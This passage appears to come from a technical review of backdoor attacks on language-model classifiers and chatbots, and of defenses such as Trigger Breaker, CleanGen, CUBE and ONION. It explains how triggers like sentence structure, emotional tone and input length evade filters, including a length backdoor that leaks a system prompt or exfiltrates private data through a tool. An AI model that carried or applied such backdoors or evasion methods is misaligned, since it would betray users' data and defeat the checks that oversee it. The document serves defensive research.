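The structural trigger caused the largest rise on both datasets, while the other two attacks, which do not impose a template, caused little change. But the rise was much smaller than expected. Moving 15% of the examples to a template with a clean share of 0.01% would alone add about 0.15 × 9.2, or 1.4, to the total, but the measured increase on SST-2 was 0.08. SCPN often misses its target template, which would reduce the effect. A template that rare would also probably be absent from 1,000 clean examples, and since the logarithm of zero is undefined, the researchers must have handled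 missing templates specially.

Counts of individual templates are more informative than the total. When Li, Yang and colleagues plotted the ten most frequent templates in the poisoned SST-2 data by label, the trigger stood out. They do not report how much these counts vary between clean datasets, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

An attacker can avoid standing out by choosing a more common template, such as the one in about 17% of SST-2 sentences. Counting within each label might catch this too. If that template is equally common in both classes and the attacker poisons 20% of the data, about 80% of the sentences with that template would have the attacker's label, up from 50%. At a poisoning rate of 1%, only about 53% would, which is hard to distinguish from chance, but it is unclear whether the attack would still work at that rate.

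Counting also requires many examples. A company that downloads a finished model usually has no training data to count, and a single triggered support ticket would not noticeably change the mix of templates in its inbox.

### Training on scrambled sentences

Shen and colleagues proposed a defense called Trigger Breaker in the same 2022 paper that compares attack success on backdoored and clean models. The defender trains on the poisoned data but disrupts the patterns in it, in two ways. Shuffling puts the words of a training sentence in random order. Mixup combines two examples by averaging the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model, v₁ and v₂, together with their labels y₁ and y₂:

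v = (1 − λ)v₁ + λv₂ and y = (1 − λ)y₁ + λy₂.

The researchers set λ to 0.5, so each example contributes half. They assume this will destroy a structure or style but leave enough information in individual words for the model to identify the topic or sentiment.

The table shows the difference in attack success between the backdoored and the clean BERT, in percentage points.

| Trigger and dataset | No defense | Trigger Breaker |
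|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure, SST-2 | 72.72 | 17.66 |
| Sentence structure, OLID | 95.43 | 23.07 |
| Sentence structure, AG's News | 88.07 | 27.65 |
| Bible style, SST-2 | 14.72 | 2.14 |
| Bible style, AG's News | 14.37 | 2.37 |

Either technique alone produced most of the reduction. On SST-2, the difference for the structural trigger fell to 22.12 points with mixup and 22.00 with shuffling. With both, BERT still classified 90.54% of clean reviews correctly.

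The small remaining differences for biblical style do not mean that the system is safe against restyled reviews. If the clean model's error rate on restyled SST-2 reviews stayed at 79.98% and the defended model's was 2.14 points higher, the attacker would still get the desired label about 82% of the time, even though the defense would have removed most of the backdoor's contribution.

Shen and colleagues also claim a large advantage over ONION, but that comparison is unreliable. In all six structural tests and most of the style tests, their results for ONION match the undefended results to two decimal places. A filter that deletes words would be unlikely to leave so many success rates unchanged.

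Trigger Breaker works during training, so a company that receives a finished model cannot use it. It also suits classifiers much better than chatbots. A hostile review is usually still recognizably hostile after shuffling, but a request to translate one sentence and summarize another may become unclear.

### Comparing each word with a clean model

CleanGen works on the output instead of the input. As the suspect model writes a reply, a clean reference model reads the same text and assigns its own probability to each token. The suspicion score of a token is

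s = p(token in the suspect model) / p(token in the reference model).

When the score reaches a threshold, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model. Suppose an angry request activates a backdoor, and the suspect model gives the first word of the attacker's reply a probability of 0.98. If the reference model gives it 0.002, the score is 490, above the threshold of 20 in the Paraesthesia tests. CleanGen then replaces the word, even if the defender doesn't know that anger was the trigger.

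*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* tested CleanGen on Llama 2 with Alpaca instructions. It cut attack success to zero for all three triggers, from 99.55% for the paper's emotional trigger, 98.75% for the dynamic structural trigger and 89.95% for the pair of inserted words. The share of good answers to ordinary instructions hardly changed. The Alpaca test set has 2,000 inputs, and zero successes in 2,000 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%.

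This is the strongest result for any defense against Paraesthesia, but the conditions were favorable because the reference model was clean and suited to the same task. A company with an equally good clean model could use it instead of the suspect one. CleanGen would be more valuable if a smaller or older reference were enough, but the experiment did not test this. A poorly matched reference might also give low probabilities to good answers, and CleanGen would then replace useful words.

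The attacker's reply in these tests was one fixed sentence that an ordinary model would almost never write. A backdoor that makes answers about a politician slightly more negative might use words that are plausible under both models, so each token could stay below the threshold even though the whole answer is biased.

### CUBE and the missing cluster

CUBE looks for clusters of similar training examples within each class and removes those that look suspicious. In the same study, it removed none of Paraesthesia's 55 poisoned questions from TREC. The other results in the table, which are also percentages, suggest that this failure may not be specific to emotion.

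| Trigger | Poisoned examples removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 0 | 0.02 |
| Dynamic sentence structure | 0 | 15.04 |
| "Current year: 2024" at the start | 0 | 5.23 |
| "Discussing OpenAI" at the start | 0 | 9.06 |
| Two inserted words | 16.36 | 2.09 |

CUBE missed even the attacks that put the same phrase at the start of every poisoned question, even though those questions should be easy to group together. Perhaps 55 examples were too few to form a separate cluster, or the settings were unsuitable for this dataset. Either way, this version of CUBE performed badly on TREC, so its results are weak evidence about whether emotional tone is especially hard to cluster.

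*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* attributes CUBE's failure to an overlap between emotional and clean examples, but its own charts of Llama 2's internal representations show emotional instructions in separate groups from neutral ones. The researchers present this separation as the reason the attack works. Both findings could be correct, since the charts use Alpaca and the CUBE test uses TREC, but a clustering method that used the right representation might do much better.

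The study also reports an AUROC of 49.99% for CUBE on emotional examples. This figure is the average of the share of poisoned examples CUBE removed (0%) and the share of clean examples it kept (99.98%). It is therefore not independent evidence that CUBE's scores are no better than chance, and it does not show how CUBE would perform with a different threshold.

### Three ways past a filter

An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defense it will face. Most attacks that pass ONION are not adaptive.

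| Why the trigger passes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Its form happens to avoid what the filter measures | The styles in BadStyle, the emotional tone in Paraesthesia, the language order in CL-Attack |
| The attacker discarded examples that were not fluent | *Hidden Killer*, BGMAttack |
| The attacker designed it against a named defense or type of defense | The modified ASPIRER triggers, the defense-aware architectural backdoor |

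Li, Yang and colleagues removed poisoned texts with very high perplexity or repeated phrases, but only from the training data. This helps hide the attack from someone who inspects the dataset. The inputs that the attacker later sends to the trained model are not screened this way, so their low perplexity in BGMAttack comes from ChatGPT's writing.

There are far fewer results for attacks designed against a particular defense. The modified ASPIRER triggers mostly evaded the two defenses they targeted. *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (2024) describes a backdoor in the model's architecture. ONION, a word filter, still partly stopped it because the trigger consists of particular tokens in the input, which the filter could delete. An attack designed around one defense may still be vulnerable to another, even an older and simpler one.

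The difference between these groups affects what a test can show. Let S(A, D) be the success rate of attack A against defense D. An attacker who knows the defense can choose the best available attack, so the rate that matters to the defender is

worst case = max over A of S(A, D).

If one attack gets past a check, an attacker who knows the check can do at least as well. The structural trigger was not designed to beat ONION, but an informed attacker can still use it, so its success is strong evidence against relying on ONION. A check that stops one attack may still fail against others. Token substitution catches the structural trigger, but the attacker could switch to another, such as BITE, which already existed when Li, He and colleagues tested their filter. On SST-2, BITE succeeded on 82.7% of inputs and the filter caught 14.0%, so at least about 69% of the triggered reviews would still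 have given the attacker the desired label.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test includes triggers that the defender did not design the filter to catch. Li, He and colleagues tested five templates whose typical opening or linking words include "if", "why", "maybe" and "and", which are the kind of word the filter protects. A sixth template with another conjunction would add little information. Testing on an emotional tone, a topic or an order of languages would be more informative, especially if someone other than the filter's designers chose the triggers.

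The test also needs an attacker who knows how the filter works and has time to respond. The defender should set the filter and its threshold before measuring the result, since adjusting them afterward would rely on knowledge a real company would lack. If the attacker fails, the report should state how much effort and access the attacker had, because a failure after one attempt is much weaker evidence that the filter works than a failure after many. If the attacker succeeds, the report should also state whether the triggered text still made sense and served the attacker's purpose.

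False alarms matter just as much, and precision can hide them. If π is the share of inputs with a trigger, R the share of these that the filter catches and F the false alarm rate, then

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F].

Token substitution's precision on the opening-clause trigger in SST-2 was about 88%, but half of the test inputs contained the trigger. If only one review in 10,000 contained it, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision below 0.1%, or roughly 1,400 alarms for each real attack caught. The filter could still be useful if an alarm only led to a second automatic check, but it would be impractical if a person had to review every alarm.

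The ordinary inputs in the test should come from the system that the filter will protect. Angry customers, lawyers and people who use a chatbot to polish their emails all write in ways that resemble known triggers. Reporting false alarms separately for such groups would show whose inputs are wrongly flagged most often, which a single average would hide.

### When the wording carries no trigger

All the triggers so far depend on something in the text, even if only its tone or the order of its clauses. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input instead. The researchers, from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, trained models to behave normally at some lengths and follow the attacker's instructions at others.

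Language models can learn this because they need to know where each token stands. The attention mechanism at the center of a modern language model does not by itself distinguish one word order from another, so developers add information about position. That information also reflects the length of the text. If L(x) is the number of tokens in input x, the backdoor can respond to any of three conditions:

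- L(x) ≥ τ, for any input of at least a chosen length;
- τ₁ ≤ L(x) ≤ τ₂, for a range of lengths;
- L(x) = τ, for one exact length.

Wen and colleagues report that 90 poisoned examples were enough for a reliable backdoor when the attacker supplies training data but does not control the training process. The poisoned examples were coherent texts of the required length, without filler that could serve as an accidental word trigger. Further tests showed that the model responded to the relative positions of tokens, not to ignored padding.

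In one attack, a long enough input made the model reveal its system prompt, even if that prompt had not appeared in training. In another, the model tried to send private information through a connected tool once an ordinary conversation passed the length threshold. The user typed no trigger and did not know one existed. Wen and colleagues present the second attack as a proof of concept, and it would be less effective if a person had to approve each use of the tool.

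A filter that examines wording can't detect a length trigger, because the perplexity can be normal, no single word is suspicious, and the sentence templates can match those of ordinary text. Paraphrasing the input might happen to shorten it enough to stop the backdoor, but a wordier paraphrase could push a harmless message over the length threshold and activate the backdoor.

A backdoor triggered by length is harder to hide, because many ordinary inputs may set it off. An exact length is more selective and would match only one message in 1,000 if lengths were spread evenly over 1,000 values, but the attacker would have to know exactly how the system counts tokens and what text it adds to the user's message. Wen and colleagues also combined length with a conventional trigger, so that the backdoor fired only when both were present.

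Checks on the model's behavior have a better chance against a length trigger. Token substitution replaces words one for one, so the input would stay about the same length and a backdoored classifier would tend to keep its suspicious label. CleanGen could react to an unusual reply whatever the trigger. A defender could also place the same question in harmless texts of different lengths and see whether the answer suddenly changes. That test would be simple to run, but the defender would first have to suspect length.
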